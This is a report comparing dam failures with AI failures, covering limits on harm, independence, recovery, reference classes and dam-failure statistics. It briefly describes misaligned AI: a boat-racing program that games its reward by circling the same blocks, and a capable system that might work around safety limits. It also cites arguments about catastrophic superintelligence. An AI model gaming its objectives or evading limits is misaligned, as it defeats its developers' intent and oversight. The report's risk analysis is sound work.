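# Why dam failures are bounded, and whether AI failures would be

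## What the comparison between dams and AI claims

A dam failure is an uncontrolled release of stored water, or the total loss of integrity of a dam, its foundation or its abutments (the ground at either end that the dam presses against). *Dam Failure*, a reference page from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), also counts barriers that hold wastewater or liquid mining waste as dams. One of its examples is a mining waste dam at Brumadinho, Brazil, which broke on 25 January 2019. At least 12 million cubic metres of waste spread into the Paraopeba River and the land around it, and more than 270 people died. Although the damage extended far downstream, the dam could release only the waste it held.

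The comparison between dams and artificial intelligence (AI) starts from the limit on how much damage any one dam can do. Many people live below dams that could kill them, and societies tolerate this partly because of that limit. If AI failures are limited in the same way, the long record of dam engineering is a useful guide to how bad they could get, but otherwise it could falsely reassure people.

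### The argument in steps

Laid out as premises, the case against leaning on the dam record runs like this:

1. The harm from a dam failure has a physical limit. The stored water carries a fixed amount of energy, and when the reservoir is empty the release is over.
2. The harm stays in one valley. Water runs downhill, and the flood wave drops and spreads as it travels until a larger river, a lake or the sea absorbs it.
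3. Engineers design each dam separately, for its own site, so dams seldom fail together.
4. Society survives the failure and rebuilds, with help from places the flood never reached.
5. AI failures may lack each of these properties.
6. So the dam record cannot, by itself, show that AI failures will stay within limits that society can bear.

Because of the word "may" in the fifth line, the argument supports only the modest conclusion in the sixth, that nobody should extend the reassurance from dams to AI without checking. The stronger claim, that AI failures have no limit, would need evidence about AI. People easily mistake either claim for the other. A critic who refutes the stronger one, for example, has not shown that dams are a good guide to AI.

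The fifth line also combines several claims, and some could be true without the others. AI failures might lack a physical limit and still be repairable, or might affect many users at once but do little harm to each. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a preprint on routes from AI failure to catastrophe, similarly requires separate explanations for the initial failure, its spread, the collapse of a protective barrier and the loss of any way to recover, since evidence for one does not establish the rest.

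The premises need qualifying even for dams. A dam holds a limited amount of water, but the harm from a failure depends on who lives downstream. UNDRR describes "hazard creep", in which new houses in the path of a possible flood increase the potential harm although the dam itself hasn't changed. An estimate of the largest possible harm therefore goes out of date. The premise that dams are designed separately also has exceptions. Brumadinho was the fifth disaster of its type in the same region in 18 years, and its ground conditions resembled those at Fundão, where another waste dam had failed in 2015. Finally, a society can rebuild after a dam fails, but rebuilding doesn't help the people who drowned.

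### Three claims inside the word "bounded"

When someone calls dam failures bounded, they usually have three different things in mind.

One claim is that harm has a **limit**, meaning that a single failure can do only so much harm and an engineer can calculate the maximum before the failure happens. The physical premise and the one-valley premise both support this claim. Another is **independence**, meaning that one dam's failure does not change the chance that any other dam fails. The last is **recovery**, meaning that people and systems the failure did not reach can be used to stop it and restore what it damaged.

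Limits on each failure, independence between failures, and the ability to recover affect the danger in different ways. Suppose a country has *N* dams and no single failure can do more than *L* in harm. The total harm can then never exceed *N* × *L*, whatever the dams have in common, but for a large *N* that ceiling may be too high to be reassuring. Independence makes reaching the ceiling unlikely. Say each of two dams has one chance in a thousand of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail that year is one in a million. If the only thing that can break either dam is a storm that breaks both, the chance is one in a thousand, even though the limit on the harm from each dam is the same. Recovery changes neither the ceiling nor these probabilities, but it determines whether the loss is temporary or permanent.

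Each of the three can hold while the others fail, and simple cases outside dams show it.

A loss can be limited even when it is irreversible and the failures that cause it are not independent. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) gives the example of NASA's Viking 1 lander, which had worked on the surface of Mars for six years when, in November 1982, engineers sent it a software update meant to protect its ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could receive no further updates, including one that would have fixed the mistake. The loss was limited to one lander, but it was permanent. The engineers were unharmed and knew roughly what had gone wrong, but they had no way to reach the lander. If NASA had sent the same update to a fleet of identical landers, it would have lost them all together, and the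 limit would have been the whole fleet.

Failures can be independent without being limited or recoverable. Two laboratories in different countries, with different staff and equipment, could each hold an engineered virus. The chance of an escape at one would not depend on whether the virus had escaped from the other. But nothing would limit the harm from either escape the way a reservoir's volume limits a flood. The virus multiplies as it spreads, so the number of people it infects depends little on how much leaked, and once it circulates widely enough, nobody can undo the release.

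Computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, show that recovery can be possible even when failures are not independent and have no useful limit. The worms that attacked Microsoft Windows in the 2000s are a standard example of the risk when many people depend on one piece of software, and *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, uses them that way. One flaw exposed every machine that shared it. The only firm limit was the number of vulnerable machines, which was little help in predicting the eventual damage. Still, owners could disconnect a computer, fix the flaw and reinstall the system.

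"Bounded" should refer only to the limit, and independence and recovery should be named separately. Otherwise a good argument for one gets counted as an argument for all three. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) makes related distinctions. It gathers definitions of systemic risk from finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems, and lists the scale of harm, its possible irreversibility and its tendency to cascade as separate dimensions.

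### Models, weights, copies and agents

Asking the same questions about AI requires knowing what counts as one unit. This is easy for dams, because each dam is one structure in one place.

An AI **model** is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on a very large set of numbers, its **weights**. A developer sets the weights by training, which means running the model on huge numbers of examples or tasks and adjusting the weights a little at a time until the results improve. Anyone who has the file of finished weights and suitable computers can run the model, and each running instance is a **copy**. Some developers keep the weights on their own machines and sell access. Others publish them for anyone to download ("open weights") and cannot take them back afterwards.

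A model on its own only produces output such as text. An **agent** is a model connected to software that lets it act. The model outputs a request, such as to search the web, run code or send a message. The software carries out the request and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step. This loop can run for many steps without a person approving each one. The connection to tools lets a mistake in the model's output cause events in the world, roughly as an open gate lets stored water cause a flood.

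One model serves many users for economic reasons. Training a leading model is expensive, but the developer pays for it only once. Copying the file costs almost nothing, though running it costs money. The same model can also translate, write code and answer customers, so a company that wants any of these has little reason to train its own. Usually, a developer trains the model, other firms build applications on it, and organizations provide those applications to their staff or customers.

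Copies of an AI model are identical, so they share every flaw. Their failures are therefore less independent than those of dams, which stand on different rock even when they are built from the same drawings. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes a tool for predicting sepsis that Epic, a maker of medical-records software, sold to hospitals. The tool had learned to rely on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, and so on whether someone had already spotted the sepsis. It did well in the company's tests but missed most cases in use. Every hospital that bought the tool got the same flaw, though the harm still occurred one patient at a time, in separate hospitals with their own doctors.

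Copies of a model with identical weights will not necessarily fail at the same time, because they get different instructions, tools and users, and a flaw may need a particular trigger. An early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved bizarrely in long conversations, which its developers had evidently not expected people to have. A user who asked one question and left would never have seen the problem. The risk of simultaneous failure from a shared flaw therefore depends on how often its trigger reaches many copies together. Models from different developers can also fail together. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* separates failures that arise because everyone adopted one model (a "monoculture") from failures that hit several models together because their makers used similar data or designs.

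Another difficulty is that "AI failure" covers at least three kinds of event, whereas engineers agree fairly well on what counts as a dam failure. An accident is a malfunction, like the sepsis tool's. Misuse is a person doing harm with a system that works as designed, and its nearest equivalent among dams is sabotage. Misalignment is a system pursuing something other than what its developer or user intended. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) describes a harmless example in which trainers rewarded a boat-racing program for hitting green blocks along the course, and it learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly. A limit that holds for accidents, such as a flood wall below a dam, may not hold for misuse or misalignment, because a person with bad intentions looks for ways around such limits, and a capable system pursuing the wrong objective might too.

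### Dams as a reference class

The reason to consult dams about AI comes from forecasting, where a **reference class** is a set of past events that a forecaster takes to be of the same kind as the event in question. For example, an insurer pricing a policy for a new driver first looks at how often similar drivers crash. That frequency is the base rate, which the insurer then adjusts for whatever is special about the new driver. Zach Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), cites psychological research showing that people who reason only from the details of their own case tend to do worse than people who begin with the record of similar cases.

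Dams seem a reasonable comparison for a forecaster who wants something firmer than intuition about AI failures. They are dangerous structures that societies build on purpose and in large numbers, and engineers have studied and learned from their long record of rare but severe failures.

The standing objection is that arguments over reference classes become "reference-class tennis", in which each side picks the class that suits it. Freitas-Groff tried several classes for advanced AI, including historic inventions, defective consumer products and the arrival of a species much more capable than the others around it. He did not include dams. His estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction differed by a factor of more than a thousand, depending on which classes he used and how he combined them. He still finds the exercise useful because it shows which comparison a high or low estimate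 rests on. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that AI risk has no useful reference class, so any probability assigned to it is a personal judgement. They do, however, use nuclear power as an analogy for AI accidents, because its safety failures were felt locally.

There are two ways to use the dam record to think about AI. One is to estimate how often AI will fail from how often dams fail. This requires the strong assumption that the two fail through similar processes. The other is to ask the same questions about AI that dam engineers ask about dams: how large the largest failure could be, and what could make several fail together. This depends much less on AI being similar to dams.

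Estimating AI risk from another technology's failure rates can mislead, because if every failure in that reference class is physically limited, its record cannot contain an unlimited one. A thousand years of dam failures would include no unlimited failure, whether or not AI could cause one. The record is informative about AI's worst case only if something else has already established that AI failures have a comparable limit.

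### Who disagrees, and the order of the tests

Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that humanity gets only one real try at building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because a bad enough failure would leave nobody to try again. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI is so different. They expect accidents from careless adoption to do harm mainly where they happen, and they call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Carlsmith responds to the claim that developers cannot learn from failures by arguing that they can still learn from less severe ones. As the discussion under *Irretrievability* brought out, much of the disagreement is over whether developers can learn enough from survivable failures to prepare for a system whose failure nobody could survive.

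Calling failures "bounded" makes three claims that can be checked separately: a single failure can do only limited damage, failures are independent of each other, and the damage can be repaired. The report tests the first two claims on dams, whose record is better, and then on AI. The dam sections also cover how often dams fail and how many people they have killed. The report then compares recovery for both technologies, because recovery matters most when damage has no limit or many units fail together. It discusses how much risk of failure a society should accept last, because the answer depends on what a single failure can do and whether anyone can repair it.

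## Working out the most that one dam failure can do

To estimate how bad a dam failure could be, an engineer starts with the lake's volume and height, which give the stored energy. The engineer also uses them to estimate how fast water would pour through the breach, the gap in the dam. From that outflow, the engineer works out how the flood would shrink on its way downstream, which land it would cover, how many people would be there and how many would die. According to *A guide to breach prediction*, the breach estimate is critical because flood maps, evacuation plans and land-use plans all depend on it. The early steps are mostly physics, but the last ones depend on how people behave, so the results become less certain along the way.

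Teton Dam in Idaho is a good case for working through the whole chain because surveyors measured the flood and historians counted the victims. The Bureau of Reclamation, the US agency responsible for many western dams, built the dam as a 93-metre earth embankment. On 5 June 1976, while the Bureau was filling the lake for the first time, leaking water eroded a hole through the embankment and the dam collapsed.

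### Stored energy and peak outflow

The energy stored behind a dam is

E = ρ · g · V · z

where ρ is the density of water (1,000 kilograms per cubic metre), g is the acceleration of gravity (9.81 metres per second squared), V is the volume of water and z is the average height it falls. That average is less than the depth of the lake, since only the water at the surface falls the whole way. In a box-shaped reservoir it would be half the depth. Real valleys are wider at the top and their floors slope, so more of the water sits high up, and three quarters of the depth is a better guess.

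Wahl's 1998 review of breach prediction for the Bureau of Reclamation lists 310 million cubic metres of water above the bottom of the Teton breach, with a depth of 77.4 metres. Taking the water's average height as three quarters of that depth, or 58 metres, gives a stored energy of about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ joules. A one-gigawatt power station takes about two days to produce as much. If all the water had fallen the full 77.4 metres, it would have released 2.4 × 10¹⁴ joules, the most that any breach of the dam could have got out of the lake. The flood gained more energy as it ran downhill below the dam, but friction with the ground removed most of it, as in any river.

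How much damage the energy does depends on how quickly it comes out. Operators can empty a lake through a pipe over several months without hurting anyone. In a failure the rate depends on how the soil erodes, which is hard to predict, so engineers fit curves to past failures. A widely used curve comes from *Peak Outflow from Breached Embankment Dam* (1995), by the engineer David Froehlich:

Q = 0.607 · V^0.295 · h^1.24

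Here Q is the peak outflow in cubic metres per second, V is the volume of water above the bottom of the breach in cubic metres, and h is the depth of that water in metres. The peak depends much more on depth than on volume. Doubling the volume raises it by 23%, while doubling the depth multiplies it by 2.4.

For Teton, the volume term is about 320 and the height term about 220, so the computed peak is 0.607 × 320 × 220, or roughly 42,700 cubic metres per second. The measured peak was 65,120, though this is also an estimate, which surveyors made 4 kilometres below the dam from the slope and shape of the channel and the height the water had reached. *The Teton Dam Failure* gives the same value in American units, 2.3 million cubic feet per second, and credits the US Geological Survey (USGS). The Bureau of Reclamation's *Teton Dam History* gives only one million. The USGS figure is the better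 test of the equation because its method and location are known, and the equation's result was 34% below it.

That is a large error, especially since Teton was one of the 22 failures used to fit the equation. Wahl tested the equation on 15 other failures. Its predictions agreed reasonably well with ten of them but not with the other five, although the measurements for some of those five were doubtful. He concluded that the equation was one of the better methods available. Froehlich later built two new models from 41 failures whose records he had checked, in *Predicting Peak Discharge from Gradually Breached Embankment Dam* (2016).

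Even with more data, a best-fit curve would run through the middle of the cases, so a good share of failures would exceed it. To estimate a maximum, someone has to draw a curve above all the known cases, and a new failure may still exceed it. One curve drawn for this purpose, which the US Soil Conservation Service published in 1981, had three of its own data points slightly above it.

Physical models help explain why the peak flow is hard to predict. Joseph Walder and Jim O'Connor related it to the speed at which water cuts down through the dam, and suggested that this speed is usually between 10 and 100 metres an hour. For Teton's lake, their formula, as Wahl reproduces it, gives a peak of about 20,000 cubic metres per second at 10 metres an hour and 140,000 at 80. The surveyed peak corresponds to about 36 metres an hour, but nobody could have known before the failure which speed to use.

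The outflow must eventually fall. The flow through a gap of width b is roughly proportional to b · y^1.5, where y is the depth of water above the floor of the gap. At first the breach grows faster than the lake drops, so the flow rises. Once the breach stops growing, the flow falls with the water level, and each halving of the depth cuts the flow to about 35% of what it was. Apart from what the river brings in during the failure, the flood cannot contain more water than the lake held, so a higher peak means a shorter flood.

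At its peak outflow rate, Teton's lake would have emptied in 79 minutes. *The Teton Dam Failure* gives the actual time as five or six hours, and Scott's *Geologic Effects of Flooding from Teton Dam Failure, Southeastern Idaho* gives it as about eight, so the average flow was around a fifth of the peak.

### Attenuation and the flood map

As the flood travels, the valley stores part of it. For any stretch of river,

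dS/dt = I − O

where S is the water in the stretch, I is the flow entering and O is the flow leaving. While the stretch is filling, less water leaves than enters, so the peak at the lower end is smaller and comes later. The water left behind drains out slowly afterwards. This lowering and spreading of the wave is called attenuation. A narrow canyon has little room to store water and does little of it, whereas a wide plain does a lot.

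Teton's flood went through both. For the first five miles it stayed in a canyon about 1,200 feet (370 metres) wide, where rafters saw a wall of water 50 feet high. Beyond the canyon it spread until it was eight miles wide near the town of Rexburg. *1976*, a web page that collects accounts of the disaster, gives a peak of 67,300 cubic feet (about 1,900 cubic metres) per second at a river gauge 71 miles from the dam. That is about 3% of the peak near the dam. At the gauge, the water rose for 21 hours before it crested, so people had far more time to react than the rafters did. The flood ended in American Falls Reservoir, which stored all of it (Ray, Kjelstrom and colleagues, 1978, *The flood in southeastern Idaho from the Teton Dam failure*).

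An engineer draws an inundation map by converting the peak flow at each point along the river into a water level and marking the land below that level. After the Teton Dam failed, USGS staff mapped the flood from field inspections and aerial photographs. Their 17 sheets, including *Teton Dam flood of June 1976, Firth quadrangle, Idaho* (USGS, 1976), cover 100 miles of valley and stop at American Falls because nothing downstream flooded.

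A flood map drawn before a dam fails depends on what the engineer assumes will go wrong. USGS hydrologists studying Jackson Lake in Wyoming calculated peak outflows of 5,450, 15,070 and 9,910 cubic metres per second for three cases, so the largest was nearly three times the smallest. An engineer estimating the most harm a failure could do has to map the worst case.

Most people killed by dam failures die close to the dam, where the flood has attenuated least. *A Procedure for Estimating Loss of Life Caused by Dam Failure* (Graham, 1999) examines 16 fatal US dam failures between 1960 and 1998. Half of the victims died within 3 miles of the dam and more than 99% within 15 miles. Most of these dams were small. Graham recommends that a loss-of-life study cover 30 miles downstream, and says that severe flooding below a very large dam could extend for 100 miles or more.

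### From flooded land to deaths

The next number is the population at risk, meaning everyone in the flooded area before any warning goes out. To find it, Graham says to "Take a snapshot and count the people." At Teton it was 25,000.

That count is the closest thing to an upper limit on deaths, because the water can only drown people it reaches. But it leaves out anyone who dies later of disease or hunger, as many did after the Banqiao disaster in China in 1975. The actual death toll is usually far lower than the count, so engineers estimate the share of people who would die.

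Graham, an engineer at the Bureau of Reclamation, based his estimates on about 40 floods, many of them from dam failures. He sorted them by three things:

- **Severity.** In a low-severity flood, buildings stay on their foundations. In a medium one, the water destroys houses, but people can still take refuge in trees or wreckage. A high-severity flood sweeps the ground clean.
- **Warning time.** This runs from the first official warning in an area until the water gets there.
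- **Understanding.** It is precise if the people giving the warning know how big the flood is, usually because someone upstream has seen it, and vague if they don't.

His suggested death rates, with the range for each in brackets, are these:

| Severity | No warning | 15–60 min, vague | 15–60 min, precise | Over 60 min, vague | Over 60 min, precise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 75% (30–100%) | 75% of those who stay | 75% of those who stay | 75% of those who stay | 75% of those who stay |
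| Medium | 15% (3–35%) | 4% (1–8%) | 2% (0.5–4%) | 3% (0.5–6%) | 1% (0.2–2%) |
| Low | 1% (0–2%) | 0.7% (0–1.5%) | 0.2% (0–0.4%) | 0.03% (0–0.06%) | 0.02% (0–0.04%) |

Some of these numbers are based on very little data. Several categories contained only one flood, and no high-severity flood came with a warning. Graham adjusted the rates by judgement so that they formed a consistent pattern.

Applying the table to Teton requires splitting the population by flood severity. The US Army Corps of Engineers' *Teton*, which describes a computer reconstruction of the disaster, reports that the flood destroyed 771 homes and damaged 3,002. If people were split in the same proportion as these homes, which is a crude assumption but adequate for a rough answer, about 5,100 were in the medium-severity zone and 19,900 in the low-severity zone. If the first group got 15 to 60 minutes of precise warning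 and the second got more than an hour, the expected toll is 5,100 × 0.02 + 19,900 × 0.0002, or about 106 deaths. With no warning for anyone, it is 5,100 × 0.15 + 19,900 × 0.01, or about 960.

The actual toll was 11, so the estimate with warning was about ten times too high, even though Graham's rates were based partly on Teton. The US Army Corps of Engineers puts direct deaths even lower, at two, because only two of the 11 people were naturally in the flood's path. The Corps attributes the low toll to an evacuation that went about as well as anyone could have hoped. Workers noticed muddy leakage at 7 a.m., five hours before the collapse, and the warnings began 75 minutes before it. It was a sunny Saturday when many residents were out and others had the local radio on, and the communities were close-knit enough that people believed the officials and church members who came to their doors.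 People left faster than the standard evacuation settings in the Corps's software could reproduce.

The failure could easily have been worse, because nobody was on duty at the dam between midnight and 7 a.m., and a slightly earlier leak might have gone unseen. Graham thought that a collapse at 3 a.m. would probably have come without warning and killed hundreds of people, even though the lake and its energy would have been the same.

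St. Francis Dam in California shows how deadly a night-time failure can be. The concrete dam had structural defects and broke three minutes before midnight on 12 March 1928. Nobody had warned the people below, and evacuation efforts began only a few hours later. About 420 people died. The lake held 47 million cubic metres, less than a sixth of Teton's, and because the dam was also lower, the stored energy was roughly a ninth of Teton's. Yet the failure killed 38 times as many people, or more than 300 times as many per unit of energy.

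The two failures differed in more than warning. Concrete dams can fail almost at once, while earth embankments usually take longer to erode. Within minutes, the water just below St. Francis was nearly 100 feet deep, and at a construction camp 17 miles away, 89 of the 150 people died. Two smaller earth dams make a fairer comparison because they released similar amounts of water. Laurel Run Dam in Pennsylvania failed without warning at 2:35 a.m. on a stormy night in 1977 and killed 40 of the 150 people at risk. Baldwin Hills Dam in Los Angeles failed on a December afternoon in 1963 after 78 minutes of warning and killed 5 of the 16,500 at risk. This comparison isn't perfect either, since most people below Baldwin Hills were in shallow water, but Graham thought a warning at Laurel Run would have brought its toll close to zero.

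Life-loss methods are least reliable for the largest dams, where a worst case matters most. FERC, the US regulator of hydroelectric dams, says in its *Engineering Guidelines* (2020) that dams under 50 feet (15 metres) dominate the historical record, and lists this as a notable weakness of such methods. The resulting estimates can be far too low. For a hypothetical 10,000 people living just below St. Francis with no warning, an equation that Graham set out to replace predicted about 550 deaths. He thought 8,000 to 10,000 was more realistic.

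The Bureau of Reclamation has since replaced Graham's method too. Its *RCEM* (2015) uses the depth of the water multiplied by its speed instead of his severity classes, and engineers read death rates off graphs. According to *Reclamation's Revised Empirical Method*, the graphs contain 79 data points and require more judgement from the user than Graham's table did.

### Energy that did not come from the lake

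Everything so far assumes that the energy comes from water falling through a broken dam, but at Vajont in northern Italy the dam never broke. On the night of 9 October 1963, a landslide of about 268 million cubic metres dropped into the lake within 20 to 30 seconds. It created a wave of about 50 million cubic metres that rose 250 metres. Part of the wave went over the dam and hit the town of Longarone, 2 kilometres downstream, where about 94% of the people died. Graham puts the total at about 2,000 deaths. This counts as a failure under the definition used here for dams, because stored water escaped out of control.

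A calculation that begins with a breach would have predicted no flood here and left out the main source of energy, the landslide. Lifting 50 million cubic metres of water by 250 metres takes 1.2 × 10¹⁴ joules, about 70% of the energy stored behind Teton. Not all the water rose that far, so the energy needed was smaller, but the landslide could easily have supplied even the full amount. If the rock weighed 2.2 tonnes per cubic metre, each metre it fell released almost 6 × 10¹² joules, so a drop of 21 metres would have been enough.

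The lake's volume limited how much water escaped at Vajont, but the formula for stored energy did not limit how violently the water moved, because it gives a maximum only if the engineer has counted everything that can put energy into the water. The landslide was finite too, and an engineer could have estimated the worst wave it could cause, but only after recognizing the slope as part of the danger from the dam.

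Besides landslides, the calculation has to include upstream dam failures and floods. Wahl describes a very small dam in Pennsylvania that failed when a much larger one upstream gave way. The equation gave a peak of 14.5 cubic metres per second for the small dam's own lake, but the observed peak was 122. When Canyon Lake Dam in South Dakota failed during a flash flood in 1972, the peak outflow was 1,420 cubic metres per second, but the river was already carrying about 1,220 into the lake. About 165 people died downstream. Graham attributes only 33 of those deaths to the dam, based on an assumed share of 20%, because nobody can know the real number.

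### How large the limit can be

A failure can have a calculable limit and still be enormous. Mosul Dam in Iraq stands on gypsum, a rock that dissolves in water. *Simulation Tigris River Flood Wave in Mosul City* (2016) gives its height as 105 metres and its capacity as 11.1 billion cubic metres. By the three-quarters rule used for Teton, a full lake holds about 8.6 × 10¹⁵ joules, nearly 50 times as much as Teton's. The equation for peak outflow gives about 180,000 cubic metres per second, though Mosul is far outside the range of dams the equation was fitted to.

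The European Commission's Joint Research Centre simulated a severe failure of Mosul Dam, with the lake at its highest level and 26% of the dam destroyed. The wave reached the city of Mosul after 1 hour and 40 minutes, with an average height of about 12 metres and up to 25 metres in places. It reached Baghdad after about three and a half days, where the water was around 2 metres deep on average and 8 at most. More than 6 million people were in its path, close to a sixth of Iraq's population, according to PreventionWeb's summary of the study. The United Nations Development Programme's *Mosul Dam Emergency Preparedness Plan* estimates that the flood would reach Baghdad sooner, within 60 to 70 hours, and affect 4 to 6 million people.

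In February 2016 the US Embassy in Baghdad warned that 500,000 to 1.47 million people would die if they did not evacuate in time, as Romey reported for *National Geographic*. That is 8% to 25% of the 6 million people in the simulation. The comparison is loose because the two figures come from different studies, but the result falls within Graham's range for a flood that destroys houses without warning. In that sense it is a worst case, since Baghdad would have days to evacuate and the water would have lost much of its force to attenuation before it arrived.

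Mosul itself would have much less time. Under the US contingency plan, which NDTV described, people there were to move five or six kilometres from the river. A healthy adult can walk that in a little over an hour, so the 100 minutes in the simulation would be enough only if the warning went out almost immediately and people believed it. In 2016 the Islamic State group controlled or was fighting over many of the most exposed areas, and according to the plan, a government-run evacuation there was unlikely.

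## Estimating how often dams fail and how many people they kill

Engineers estimate how likely a dam is to fail by dividing the number of past failures by the number of dam-years, where a dam-year is one dam in service for one year. For example, ten dams in service from 1923 to 2023 add up to 1,000 dam-years. If one of them failed in that time, the rate would be 1 in 1,000 a year. Published rates differ widely because nobody has a complete count of either failures or dams.

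### A rate for American dams

*Estimated Rates of Failure for Dams in the United States* (Dupuis, de Melo and Rix, 2023) counts 2,694 failures in 5,628,516 dam-years. This is a rate of 0.00048 failures per dam per year, or about one failure for every 2,100 dam-years. The dam-years come from a government inventory of more than 90,000 dams, and the failures come from a historical database.

The database held only 2,543 of those failures. The engineers estimated the rest, old failures that nobody recorded, using a method from earthquake research. They assumed that every deadly failure was recorded and that the share of failures that are deadly has stayed constant, so they could use the deadly failures in each period to estimate how many nonfatal ones were missing. They call the second assumption dubious and describe their rates as rough order-of-magnitude figures.

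The average also hides a large effect of age:

| Age of dam | Failures per dam-year |
|---|---|
| 0–5 years | 0.00183 |
| 5–10 years | 0.00069 |
| 10–20 years | 0.00036 |
| 20–50 years | 0.00026 |
| 50–100 years | 0.00043 |
| 100–200 years | 0.00061 |

Multiplying each rate by the number of years it applies to gives a new dam about a 2.4% chance of failing in its first 50 years. More than a third of that risk falls in the first five years. Teton, for example, broke while its lake was filling for the first time. The rise in the failure rate after 50 years comes from earth and rockfill dams, while other types, including concrete, kept getting safer with age. Overall, concrete dams failed at a rate of 0.00035 a year, earth dams at 0.00045 and timber dams at 0.00392.

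### ICOLD's count of large dams

The main worldwide count comes from the International Commission on Large Dams (ICOLD), a professional body. It defines a large dam as one more than 15 metres high, or more than 5 metres high with over 3 million cubic metres of water behind it. In an update of its Bulletin 99, ICOLD (2019) lists 322 failures up to May 2018, including a few at smaller dams that it thought instructive. After excluding some Asian data, it counts 311 failures among 35,230 dams, or 0.88%.

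That percentage is the share of dams that have failed so far, regardless of their age, not a yearly rate. ICOLD also gives a percentage for each period, which falls from 2.20% (up to 1900) to 0.12% (after 2000). These are hard to compare because the earliest period covers centuries and the latest less than 18 years. The last column below gives rough yearly rates, based on dam-years estimated by multiplying the average of the number of dams at the start and end of each period by the period's length.

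| Period | Failures | Dams at end of period | ICOLD's percentage | Failures per dam-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1900 | 35 | 1,588 | 2.20% | not calculable |
| 1901–1925 | 54 | 3,808 | 1.42% | 0.00080 |
| 1926–1950 | 41 | 7,375 | 0.56% | 0.00029 |
| 1951–1975 | 77 | 19,724 | 0.39% | 0.00023 |
| 1976–2000 | 63 | 30,829 | 0.20% | 0.00010 |
| 2001–May 2018 | 40 | 33,470 | 0.12% | 0.00007 |

For the whole 20th century, this method gives a failure rate of 0.0002 per dam per year. *Risk Analysis of Earth-Rock Dam Failures Based on Fuzzy Event Tree* reports the same rate for dams worldwide in that century, excluding wars.

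The yearly failure rate fell by a factor of about eleven in a century. Better engineering probably accounts for much of that, but the average dam also got older. In 1975, nearly two thirds of the large dams in ICOLD's count were less than 25 years old. By 2018, fewer than a tenth were built after 2000, so many more had already survived their early, most dangerous years.

Estimates of how many failures happen in those early years vary by source. According to one chapter of ICOLD's bulletin, half of all failures happen in the first five years of a dam's life, but according to its conclusion, it is the first ten. In the American data of Dupuis and colleagues, about 40% of failures happened in the first ten years. The National Performance of Dams Program (NPDP) at Stanford University also collects records of American failures, and its *Dam Failures in the U.S.* gives only 12% for the first ten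 years, including the first filling.

### Why the American rate is higher

The American rate of 0.00048 is about three times ICOLD's average since 1901 and about seven times its rate since 2000. Of the 1,645 American failures that NPDP lists between 1848 and 2017, only 99 were at dams 15 metres or higher. The failures of smaller dams explain why one country can have eight times as many failures as ICOLD lists for the whole world. They don't by themselves explain the higher rate, because small dams also supply most of the dam-years. To explain it, small dams would have to fail more often per year than large ones. But in ICOLD's count, 0.64% of the dams under 15 metres have failed, against 1.00% of those between 15 and 30 metres. ICOLD suspects that this is because fewer people report the failure of a small dam.

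Estimates of the failure rate also depend on what counts as a failure. ICOLD leaves out accidents to spillways, gates and outlets, while Dupuis and colleagues gave every uncontrolled release in their database equal weight, however little harm it did. They note that people can often still prevent a catastrophe after a release begins. Their rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often a dam collapses and releases its whole reservoir.

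Estimates also depend on how completely failures are recorded. Dupuis and colleagues found that dams built after 1990 failed at a rate of 0.00144 a year, more than seven times the rate for dams built between 1950 and 1970. Newer dams have spent more of their lives in the risky early years, but the difference was still about fivefold after a regression adjusted for age and type. They attribute this mainly to better record-keeping. If they are right, their correction for lost records was too small.

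The same problem affects any claim about a trend. Duminda Perera of the United Nations University told reporters that no global database of failures exists, according to PreventionWeb. He found reports of more than 170 failures between 2015 and 2019, or about 34 a year. ICOLD lists about two a year since 2000. A university report Perera co-wrote describes a steep rise in failures since 2005, but ICOLD's rate falls over much the same period. The two counts cover different dams, and small failures are now reported much more widely than they were.

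The number of dams is also uncertain. A 2023 review for the World Bank found at least 15 global datasets of dams, each with a different number of records. ICOLD's register lists about 62,000 dams worldwide, fewer than the American inventory lists for the United States alone.

### The missing Chinese failures

The Asian data that ICOLD set aside are almost certainly China's. ICOLD noticed that only 0.19% of Asia's large dams appeared to have failed, compared with 0.8% to 1.5% in most other regions. It removed 23,841 Asian dams and 11 failures from its analysis, and its appendix lists exactly 11 failures for China. *Using the DEMATEL-VIKOR Method in Dam Failure Path Identification* counts 3,520 Chinese failures between 1954 and 2016, at dams of all sizes.

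ICOLD's failure rate of 0.55%, before its adjustment, is too low because it includes China's dams but omits most of their failures. Excluding both China's dams and their failures gives 0.88%, but that leaves out about two fifths of the world's large dams.

The estimated share of large dams that have failed worldwide could change by a factor of nearly four, depending on how one treats China's 23,841 missing dams. If they had failed as often as the others, there would be about 210 failures among them, and the worldwide share would be 0.88%. But *Risk Analysis of Earth-Rock Dam Failures* gives China a yearly failure rate of 0.00088, more than four times the world average it quotes. If the same ratio held for large dams, about 920 of China's would have failed and the worldwide share would be about 2.1%. That figure is only an illustration, because the Chinese rate may not carry over to large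 dams.

University of Waterloo's *Historical frequency and impact of dam failures* summarizes a study by Rana and colleagues (2022), which estimated that 33,424 large reservoirs were built worldwide between 1965 and 2020, and that between 394 and 608 failed in those years. This gives a cumulative failure rate of 1.2% to 1.8%, or about 0.7% without China. The failures seem to include dams built before 1965, such as Banqiao, but the count of reservoirs does not, which would make the rate too high.

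Leaving China out also distorts the trend, because it omits the worst decades and the largest improvement. China had about 112 failures a year from 1954 to 1979, 27 a year from 1980 to 1999, and 4 a year from 2000 to 2016.

### Deaths and the heavy tail

Most dam failures kill nobody. According to NPDP, fewer than 4% of American failures caused deaths, yet one of them, at South Fork Dam in 1889, killed 2,209 people in Johnstown, Pennsylvania. The distribution of deaths has a heavy tail, meaning that a few very large events make up much of the total. A typical failure is therefore a poor guide to the average death toll, which depends on whether the record happens to include one of these events.

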